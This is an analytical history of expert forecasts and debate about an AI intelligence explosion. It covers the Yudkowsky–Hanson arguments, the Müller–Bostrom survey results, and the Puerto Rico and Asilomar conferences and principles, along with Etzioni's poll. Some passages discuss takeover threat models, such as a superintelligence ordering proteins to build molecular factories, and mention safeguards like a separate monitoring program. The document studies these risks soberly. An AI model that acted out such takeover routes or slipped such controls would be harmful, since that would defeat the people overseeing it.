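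Yudkowsky suspected that science had become bad at using extra people, rather than short of discoveries. He also argued that the effect of adding researchers is a poor guide to what better researchers could do, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. Many projects also have to happen in sequence, so ten times the staff can't finish them in a tenth of the time, but people who think ten times faster might.

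Chess programs, too, had improved through better methods as well as faster machines. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. But people had found those methods, so the comparison shows that large gains in software were possible without showing that a program could find them itself.

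Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns came from human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should also have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient. Instead, the human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it now uses about 20% of the body's energy.

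A critic can reply that people outdo chimpanzees largely because language lets them share and accumulate knowledge, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky took this seriously, but he doubted that a species as young as humans had already passed every important threshold. For instance, people still can't copy themselves onto new hardware or rewrite their own code.

The fossil record is good evidence against the extreme view that every small gain in intelligence requires a vastly larger brain. It can't show how hard the next improvement will be for engineers. Yudkowsky himself wrote that one could not reasonably expect human engineers to face the same difficulties as evolution.

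### Bottlenecks in hardware and experiments

An AI that knew how to improve itself might still have to wait for hardware. If the first human-level AI already used a large share of the world's computing power, it might remain slow until manufacturers built more chips. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, but replied that an AI with so much hardware and such poor software would gain even more from better software. His reply assumes that the AI could find better software without large computing experiments, which the chip shortage would also delay.

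Experiments in other sciences could cause longer delays. Particle physicists need expensive accelerators that take a long time to build, and Yudkowsky wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. He argued that most fields aren't like astronomy, because most laboratories shut down overnight so that researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main constraint, it would run around the clock. If it did become the constraint, investors would have a reason to pay for faster instruments.

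Building new instruments still takes longer than rewriting software. Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of such delays with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. Because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, the total doubled every two minutes instead of every tenth of a second. If an AI's growth depended on new chip factories and instruments, people might likewise have time to react, even if nothing stopped the growth.

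Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence could get around the delay, perhaps by working out how proteins fold, ordering custom-made ones from laboratories by email and using them to build molecular factories. He wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, such technology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020, but molecular factories have not followed. AlphaFold is a narrow system and not a superintelligence, but the lack of molecular factories since then suggests that predicting structures was a smaller part of the work than Yudkowsky supposed.

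### What could have changed their minds

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred the outside view, which means forecasting from the past rate of progress rather than from a picture of how the remaining problems will be solved. He thought it was too easy to invent theories about the distant future, and that people should rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar events. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed that any superintelligence would emerge gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found one plausible at all, because he thought observation was a better guide to the world than imagination.

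Yudkowsky replied that past trends reflect their causes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, describes what engineers with human brains achieved. He saw no reason for the doubling time to stay the same if their successors thought a million times faster. He also complained that each user of the outside view picked a different set of past cases. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, Hanson used jumps in economic growth, and one online commenter used past predictions of a new world, none of which had come true.

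In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the next jump in growth did not fit the earlier ones. Hanson put the chance of that at a quarter to a half, so even a clear break in the pattern would have been only weak evidence against his method. He wanted Yudkowsky to present an analysis as detailed as those in economic growth research. He also couldn't recall a small team suddenly gaining power by using tools to improve its tools, so a real example would presumably have shifted his view.

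Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if much faster and better-designed minds made slower progress than human engineers. Testing this would require building such minds first. He would also have changed his plans drastically if a mathematical model fitted the historical record and ruled out an explosion, though he admitted he would expect to find a mistake in the model.

Yudkowsky made one prediction that people could check earlier. He expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with few cases in between. An AI that improved itself slowly and steadily for many years would have been evidence against him. In 2013 he noted that every existing AI had got stuck, as he had predicted, but Hanson would have predicted that too.

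The most useful evidence would have been how much AI systems sped up AI research, but in 2014 they did too little of it to measure. In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated how progress depends on its inputs, and measurements of AI's own contribution came only in the 2020s. Early measurements might not have settled the argument either, because first-year growth in the model above varies little with p. Ability rises by 10.3% if p is 0.5, 10.5% if p is 1, and 11.1% if p is 2.

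## 2012–2013: the Müller–Bostrom survey

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short form to four groups of experts, so wording could not explain differences between the groups' answers. They issued 549 invitations and received 170 replies (31%). People mostly remember the survey for its estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. The four groups' dates were within ten years of each other. The groups disagreed far more about how soon superintelligence would follow, so the overall answer to that question depends heavily on who replied.

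### The four groups

- PT-AI consisted of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Of the 88 invited, 43 replied (49%).
- AGI consisted of people who attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts and risks. They were committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence, and most of them did technical work. Of the 111 invited, 72 replied (65%).
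- EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers. Of about 250 members, 26 replied (10%).
- TOP100 consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They worked mostly on technical AI, were older and more senior than the average academic, and included many Americans. Of these, 29 replied (29%).

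The AGI group received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the replies, while the most cited researchers supplied 17%. A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one form but counted the reply in every group they belonged to, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have responded.

### What counted as HLMI

Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI for a machine able to practise "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "human-level intelligence" because it is hard to define and some researchers resist the idea. They also avoided established terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp.

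The invitation partly undid this effort by stating that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients who disliked that way of talking about AI therefore knew they would be contributing to a book that used it.

The definition could also be read in very different ways. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents raised further problems in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the survey's website. One pointed out that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as a single profession than if every speciality counts separately. Another thought a bundle of narrow programs, such as one for medical diagnosis and one for legal work, might qualify without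 being generally intelligent. Mark Bishop took the definition to require one system that could master most professions at once. He couldn't seriously imagine a machine doing that, and said he had to answer "never".

Two people with identical views about the technology could therefore give dates decades apart if one was thinking of the bundle and the other of Bishop's single system.

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, to get them to think about what it would involve. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by artificial neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. The last three together produced most of the progress of the following decade. Only whole brain emulation clearly divided the groups, as 46% of the AGI group ticked it and nobody in TOP100 did. The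 approaches people chose had no useful correlation with the dates they gave.

### The dates

The medians for each group were:

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
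| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall 50% date was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. A gap of a decade or less is small for such an uncertain event, especially between a group that included many critics of AI and a group trying to build general AI. The most cited researchers were not consistently the most cautious, since their 90% date was earlier than the philosophers and theorists'.

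The mean dates were 2036, 2081 and 2183, which are 14, 41 and 108 years later than the medians for 10%, 50% and 90%. The gap grows because respondents agreed fairly well about the earliest plausible arrival but very poorly about the latest. A few late answers are enough to cause this, since at most 142 people named a year for 90%, and a single answer of 5000, the latest year on the form, would raise the mean by about 20 years.

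In the comments published by PT-AI, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers suggested allowing for very late dates because AI might meet an obstacle as unforeseen as the one Kurt Gödel found to David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics. That hope looked plausible in 1900 but not by 1935. Kuipers didn't think Gödel's theorem itself was an obstacle to AI. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, was more struck by recent progress. The panel's report had described the pace as somewhat disappointing, but Selman now thought that more data, more computing power and better techniques were speeding the field up. He called its successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

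Even the medians leave out everyone who ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom counted 2 such answers for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that HLMI would ever exist would correctly tick "never" for the 90% date. The 2075 median for that date therefore describes only respondents who were at least 90% confident that HLMI would come eventually. If "never" counted as later than any year, the median would be the answer about three-fifths of the way through the list of years, sorted from earliest to latest, instead of halfway.

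Some respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the question about research approaches, but only 7 ticked "never" for the 50% date, so at least 23 people must have ticked the first without the second. They may have thought that no single method would be enough, left the date blank, or filled in the short form without much thought about whether their answers were consistent.

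### From HLMI to superintelligence

In the takeoff question, Müller and Bostrom described superintelligence as a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents' overall median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10% within 2 years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years. The mean estimates were 19% and 62%.

The 75% figure is high largely because of the AGI group, whose median was 90%. The other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. Averaging the four medians in proportion to the number of replies gives about 70%, fairly close to the actual result. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives 62%, and using only the two technical groups, EETN and TOP100, gives 52%. An average of medians is not the same as a median of everyone's answers, but this rough calculation is good enough to show that the headline figure would have been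 noticeably lower if all the groups had replied at the same rate.

According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fairly describes the AGI group's view, but the most cited researchers thought superintelligence within that time was as likely as not.

All four groups gave superintelligence within 2 years a low probability, and Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the survey didn't ask about any period between 2 and 30 years. Someone who answered 15% for 2 years and 90% for 30 might have expected the transition to take 4 years, which would be a fast takeoff, or 25, which would be a slow one. The 30-year answer doesn't measure belief in an intelligence explosion either, since the many small innovations Robin Hanson describes could add up to superintelligence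 in 30 years without an explosion.

Some respondents may have given low answers because they doubted that HLMI was possible, not because they expected a slow takeoff. According to the comments on PT-AI, Bishop thought that the definition left him no choice but to answer zero to this question and "never" to the one about dates. His zero seems to reflect doubt that a machine could master most professions, which he was supposed to set aside for this question. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that people who didn't believe in HLMI had to assume it to fill in the form, and predicted that this would make the answers very difficult to interpret. If many sceptics answered as Bishop did, the medians understate how quickly respondents thought superintelligence would follow HLMI. The AGI group's high response rate would have the opposite effect, and the published figures do not show which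 effect is larger.

### Good and bad outcomes

The mean probabilities that each group gave to the five long-run outcomes for humanity were:

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
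| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The overall figures on PT-AI's results page differ from those in the paper and add up to 110%, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

Müller and Bostrom pointed out the split between the two more theoretical groups, PT-AI and AGI, and the two technical ones. The theoretical groups put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, and the technical groups at 6% and 8%. The division is odd in that most members of the AGI group did technical work. Members of both theoretical groups had attended conferences where people discussed the nature and future of AI at length, which may have made them more worried or attracted people who already were. The AGI group gave the highest figure for catastrophe and one of the highest for an extremely good outcome, so its members apparently differed from the technical groups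 mainly in expecting the effects to be large.

The paper's figure of a one in three chance of a bad outcome is the sum of the last two columns, which is 31% for all respondents. For the most cited researchers the sum is 21%, most of it for an outcome that is bad on balance but not catastrophic. Such an outcome need not involve machines escaping control. Several respondents commented on unemployment, and on a few rich owners of the technology leaving everyone else with little. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in machine learning, objected to the question. He thought that people disagree too much about what is good for there to be a single "impact on humanity", and that the form didn't specify what to compare the future with.

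A few extreme answers do not fully explain the TOP100 group's mean. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the group's 29 respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. This figure doesn't cover the 71 people who did not reply. Dafoe and Russell were responding to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had criticised Bostrom's use of the survey and run his own poll.

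### The people who did not reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that AI was on the wrong track, gave a keynote lecture at the PT-AI conference but refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". He told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing the questions was a waste of time. They quoted him, with permission, as typical of a wider worry that non-response bias had made the published dates too early.

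Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this. Their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and they sent two reminders. Afterwards they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to take part, which three did.

The two late respondents from TOP100 gave very early dates for HLMI. The differences printed in the paper imply that, on average, they gave it a 10% chance by 2015, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. The single late respondent from PT-AI gave dates later than that group's median at all three probabilities. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the sample was too small for confidence, but that they had found no support for the worry.

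The check was too weak to find much. Of the 28 people Müller and Bostrom pressed, 25 still did not reply, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion would probably be among them. They did not check the EETN group, where nine in ten had not replied, because they had contacted it through a mailing list and didn't know who had responded. They published the comparison only for the dates. Nobody knows whether the non-respondents would have given different answers about takeoff, the question on which the groups disagreed most.

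When only 29 of 100 people reply, the median for the whole group could be almost any date. Even if all 29 had given a 50% date before 2100, the median for all 100 would be after 2100 if at least 51 of the 71 who did not reply would have given a date after 2100.

PT-AI and AGI members had been to conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, while most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of them. Müller and Bostrom thought this explained the difference in response rates. Conference attendance may have affected the answers too, since some people received the form about ten days after spending several days in Oxford at a meeting about general AI and its risks, when those ideas were still fresh in their minds.

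Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. That is a sensible limit, but they also concluded that the experts' view was reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence before it was too late. Their second argument, which didn't depend on the survey, was that they knew of no compelling reason to think that AI progress would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity.

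Müller and Bostrom (2014, *Questionnaire*) hoped that someone would later repeat the exact questionnaire to see how opinion had changed. They also put a version online for the general public.

### In *Superintelligence* and the press

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expanded HLMI to "human-level machine intelligence", the idea that he and Müller had deliberately kept out of the questionnaire. He printed the dates for all four groups, but for takeoff he showed only TOP100 (the most cited researchers), at 50%, and the combined sample, at 75%. Readers therefore could not see that the AGI group's 90% accounted for much of the difference.

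Bostrom was otherwise careful with the numbers, warning that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He drew only what he called a weak conclusion, that HLMI had a fair chance of arriving by mid-century and might lead to superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. He thought the respondents were too confident that HLMI would arrive by 2075 or even 2100, but he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon after it.

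Most popular accounts lost the distinction between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald listed several reasons to distrust such forecasts, then ended by saying that the field's brightest minds were predicting "the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury". The median respondent had given even odds that a machine able to match typical people at most jobs would exist by 2040. Superintelligence was a separate question, covering up to 30 years after such a machine existed.

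In a passage that Ogilvy reposted, the blog Wait But Why described the respondents as hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences. At most 170 people responded, and 55 of the replies came from groups unconnected to a conference. The blog also labelled the three median dates "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic". Calling 2075 "pessimistic" makes it sound like the worst case, but a 90% date leaves a one in ten chance that HLMI comes later or never.

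A review in the magazine Reason, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, apparently mistook a probability for a share of the experts. The reviewer wrote that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years, but the survey had found that half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2022. In a LessWrong discussion of the sentence, *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, one reader noticed from a graph in the paper that about one respondent in ten had given a 50% chance by around 2020, so the reviewer may have been nearly right by accident.

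A White House report, quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a web page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited the survey as an example of how to monitor the field. The report correctly stated that half of the respondents thought HLMI at least 50% likely by 2040. It also stated that 80% believed human-level AI would eventually exist, but this figure doesn't appear in the survey paper. It may be rounded from the 83.5% who did not tick "never" for the 90% date. If so, it understates how many respondents believed human-level AI would eventually exist, because only 4% ticked "never" for the 50% date.

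When the White House asked for comments that year, AAAI replied that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. The survey does not contradict this. A researcher who gave the TOP100 medians for HLMI and takeoff could consistently put the chance of superintelligence by 2080 as low as 25%, while one who gave the AGI group's medians would have to put it at 45% or more by 2070.

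## 2014–2017: expert meetings, public letters and a poll of AAAI Fellows

Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, helped plan public discussions of the intelligence explosion as members of the organising committees for conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in January 2017. Thousands of people signed the statements from these meetings. Answers from a Stanford study panel and a poll of senior AI researchers in 2016 were more sceptical. The statements, the Stanford report and the poll give no probability for a fast takeoff, so their exact wording matters.

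### Why the mood changed

In slides for the Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings about risk had come from people outside AI, and that the panelists had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. He gave these reasons:

- Machine perception was starting to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it, but robots could not really see or hear. Selman wrote that even Stanley, a well-known driverless car of 2005, drove around "blind". Engineers could now connect working perception to the older methods.
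- Deep learning had succeeded. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that the field had not anticipated this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.
- Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale the field had never seen.

"A good fraction" could mean a fifth of researchers or two-thirds, and Selman cited no poll. But he had co-written the panel's report, so he was in a good position to compare the two moods.

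Selman's reasons, like the panel's remark about disappointing progress, mostly concern when human-level AI will arrive. One also bears on takeoff. He thought the success of deep learning supported the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis" that machine intelligence depends mainly on enough computing power. If so, an AI that designed better AI might still have to wait for more chips, which would slow a takeoff. A researcher could therefore accept all of Selman's reasons, expect human-level AI decades sooner and still become less inclined to expect an explosion.

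Selman also listed things machines still couldn't do, such as common-sense reasoning. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI: if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", which one was made of Styrofoam? Within about five years, language models could answer most questions of this kind.

Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, but that they had not agreed on what to do about it. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had faced an immediate danger from particular experiments, which they could contain or ban. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the main one.

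The change may also have been smaller than it looked, because some members of the 2009 panel had never doubted that machines could improve themselves. A newspaper article quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* says that David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on the intelligence explosion, believed intelligent machines would inevitably be able to design and build smarter versions of themselves. That belief is compatible with the panel's scepticism if he expected the process to be distant or slow.

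### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held the first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers separated the question of whether and when people would create human-level AI from the question of its consequences, which surveys often blur. Participants discussed the first question on the Sunday morning, and the organisers asked them to leave the second for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

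Despite this title, the questions listed for the afternoon began with "If an intelligence explosion happens" and went on to likely outcomes and how to improve them. The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. The discussion panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, Vinge and Yudkowsky. This session had several committed advocates of the intelligence explosion, whereas the AAAI panel had included none. Hanson, the idea's best-known critic, was at the conference, but the programme lists him on the previous day's economics panel.

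The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. About a fifth of them belonged to the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all of which worked on risks from advanced AI. The others included economists, lawyers and many prominent AI researchers. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission. These rules helped people speak freely, but they also mean outsiders can't count how many participants expected an intelligence explosion.

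The public result was a short open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 8,000. Signatories agreed that:

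- AI research was progressing steadily, and its effect on society would probably grow.
- The potential benefits were huge, and researchers should look for ways to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls".
- Research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and people could start on it immediately.

The letter gives no date for human-level AI and does not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or human extinction. Signing it did not require believing that superintelligence was dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom could sign it alongside Etzioni and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who were both publicly sceptical of such fears. A newspaper reader who saw Musk's and Stephen Hawking's names on the list might still have taken the letter for a warning about superintelligence.

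The letter recommended a longer paper with the same title, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out research topics and came closer to a forecast. They wrote that estimates varied widely of the chance that researchers would, in the foreseeable future, build systems that learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. But few researchers, they added, would argue with great confidence that the chance was negligible. They argued that the probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

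They supported this with two famous mistakes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". Two examples are enough to show that a confident "no" is unsafe, and the argument depends only on that, although it would be easy to list equally embarrassing optimistic predictions, such as the one that Darrach attributed to Minsky in 1970. The comparison with insurance is weaker. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy reliably pays out, but nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would help to control a machine that no one yet knew how to build.

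The paper describes a technical problem with recursive self-improvement. Suppose a system rewrites itself many times and must prove mathematically that each new version is safe. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the obvious method of proof fails when the new version has similar powers of reasoning. Russell and his co-authors do not estimate how likely such systems are. They call research on an intelligence explosion potentially valuable, then quote at length the "overall skepticism" of the AAAI panel from six years earlier, which is the only expert opinion they offer on the question.

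### Asilomar and its principles

The second conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and the attendees, including Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, and the sceptics Etzioni and LeCun. Etzioni and LeCun both took part in the morning panel on creating human-level AI. The afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", had a panel of nine: Selman, Chalmers, Musk, Tallinn, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Stuart Russell, the writer Sam Harris and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Only Hassabis was on both panels. The afternoon panel's questions were about which outcomes were likely and desirable "if we succeed in building human-level AGI".

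Seven researchers, including Selman and Katja Grace, discussed the question of speed more directly at a workshop just before the conference. Their topic was "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" The organisers did not turn these three options into a survey.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers surveyed participants about a set of principles. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI, drafted a list from the areas of overlap, and revised it after surveying attendees before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked everyone which versions they supported and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

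Most of the 23 concern matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", bear on superintelligence. The table is based on the text in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

| Principle | What a signatory accepts | What a signatory can still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | There is no consensus, so people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" | That AI will ever reach human level |
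| 20. Importance | Advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves matching care | That this change is likely, or will come this century |
| 21. Risks | People must plan for risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact | That the expected impact of a catastrophe is large |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous, need "strict safety and control measures" | That anyone can build such a system |
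| 23. Common good | People should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | That superintelligence is possible |

Principle 22 comes closest to addressing the intelligence explosion. It is a rule about a kind of machine, and someone can support it without expecting the machine to exist. Participants could accept it whether they put the chance of an explosion at 1% or 80%. Its inclusion is still weak evidence that few participants thought the idea absurd, since a group that did would probably have removed it.

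Signatories accepted principle 19 but disagreed about its implications. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that a scientist shouldn't make strong assumptions, but he was bothered that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, read the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), the AI researcher Bill Hibbard went further and overstated principles 19 and 20, taking them to describe AI's "unlimited potential".

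Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by an attendee, describes most of the conference's principles as "generic platitudes". A philosopher led a calm discussion at the author's table, while people at other tables reportedly "did everything short of come to blows". The author thought the conference had been very successful at making everyone aware that everyone else valued safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

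The post also suggests why opinion might have seemed to change faster than it did. One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. It is impossible to tell from one second-hand story how common this was, but if there were many such people, researchers in earlier years were less sceptical than they appeared in public, and the conferences partly revealed concerns that already existed.

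### The Stanford report

The One Hundred Year Study on AI, the Stanford project that grew out of the AAAI panel, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), four months before the Asilomar conference. The report, which had 17 authors, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future.

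The report's overview, which appears in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), makes the bolder claim that, unlike in films, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Many people who worried about superintelligence would have agreed that no such robots were on the horizon. But the claim that they are probably impossible is the kind of strong assumption about upper limits on what machines can do that principle 19 warns against, and the overview offers no argument for it. The authors may have meant only the robot armies seen in films, in which case the sentence has little bearing on a program that improves AI software.

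The authors argued more convincingly that there was no "general purpose" AI, because each application took years of focused research and had to be carefully built for its purpose. That was a fair description of the field in 2016, and it gave some reason to doubt that one system would soon take over AI research. It became outdated within a few years, when companies began to adapt single large models to many tasks.

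The study's scope also limits what the report shows. The panel looked at eight areas of life, such as transport, healthcare and education, in a typical North American city up to 2030. Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, said in Space Daily's *Stanford hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* that AI would create "profound challenges" for jobs and incomes. A panel with this scope had little reason to examine an event that most of its members probably placed after 2030.

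In a news article that the website Gotcha! reposted, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the report's claim about superhuman robots controversial and said some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic. In the same article, Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too rosy. He returned to the subject in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he found it surprising that AI researchers themselves now claimed that superhuman AI was impossible. The report's claim was slightly weaker than that, because it included the word "probably".

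### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who wrote the Stanford report with 16 others, objected to the way Bostrom had used the 2012–2013 survey and wanted to ask the field's leading figures directly. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous form on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for major contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Eighty replied (41%). AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) summarises the poll.

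The form contained one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. It then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
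| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers did not regard superintelligence as a present concern.

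The poll is good evidence that few of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence by 2041. It had a higher response rate than Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most cited researchers, and nearly three times as many replies. But the Fellows weren't asked for probabilities. A Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 1% chance would both reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years".

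It also doesn't measure views on takeoff. The invented forecasters Ana and Ben disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but both would have ticked "more than 25 years".

### The reply to Etzioni

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine on 2 November 2016. They objected mainly that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Neither Russell's nor Bostrom's concern about superintelligence depended on its being close. Russell, who was among the researchers most worried about it, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom had written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early.

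They also argued that the two surveys agreed. In Müller and Bostrom's, more than half of the most cited researchers had given dates over 25 years away for even a 50% chance of HLMI, so most experts would put superintelligence at least that far off. Etzioni had not asked about the effects of HLMI, so only the earlier survey could show whether experts saw a threat, and its results suggested that many did.

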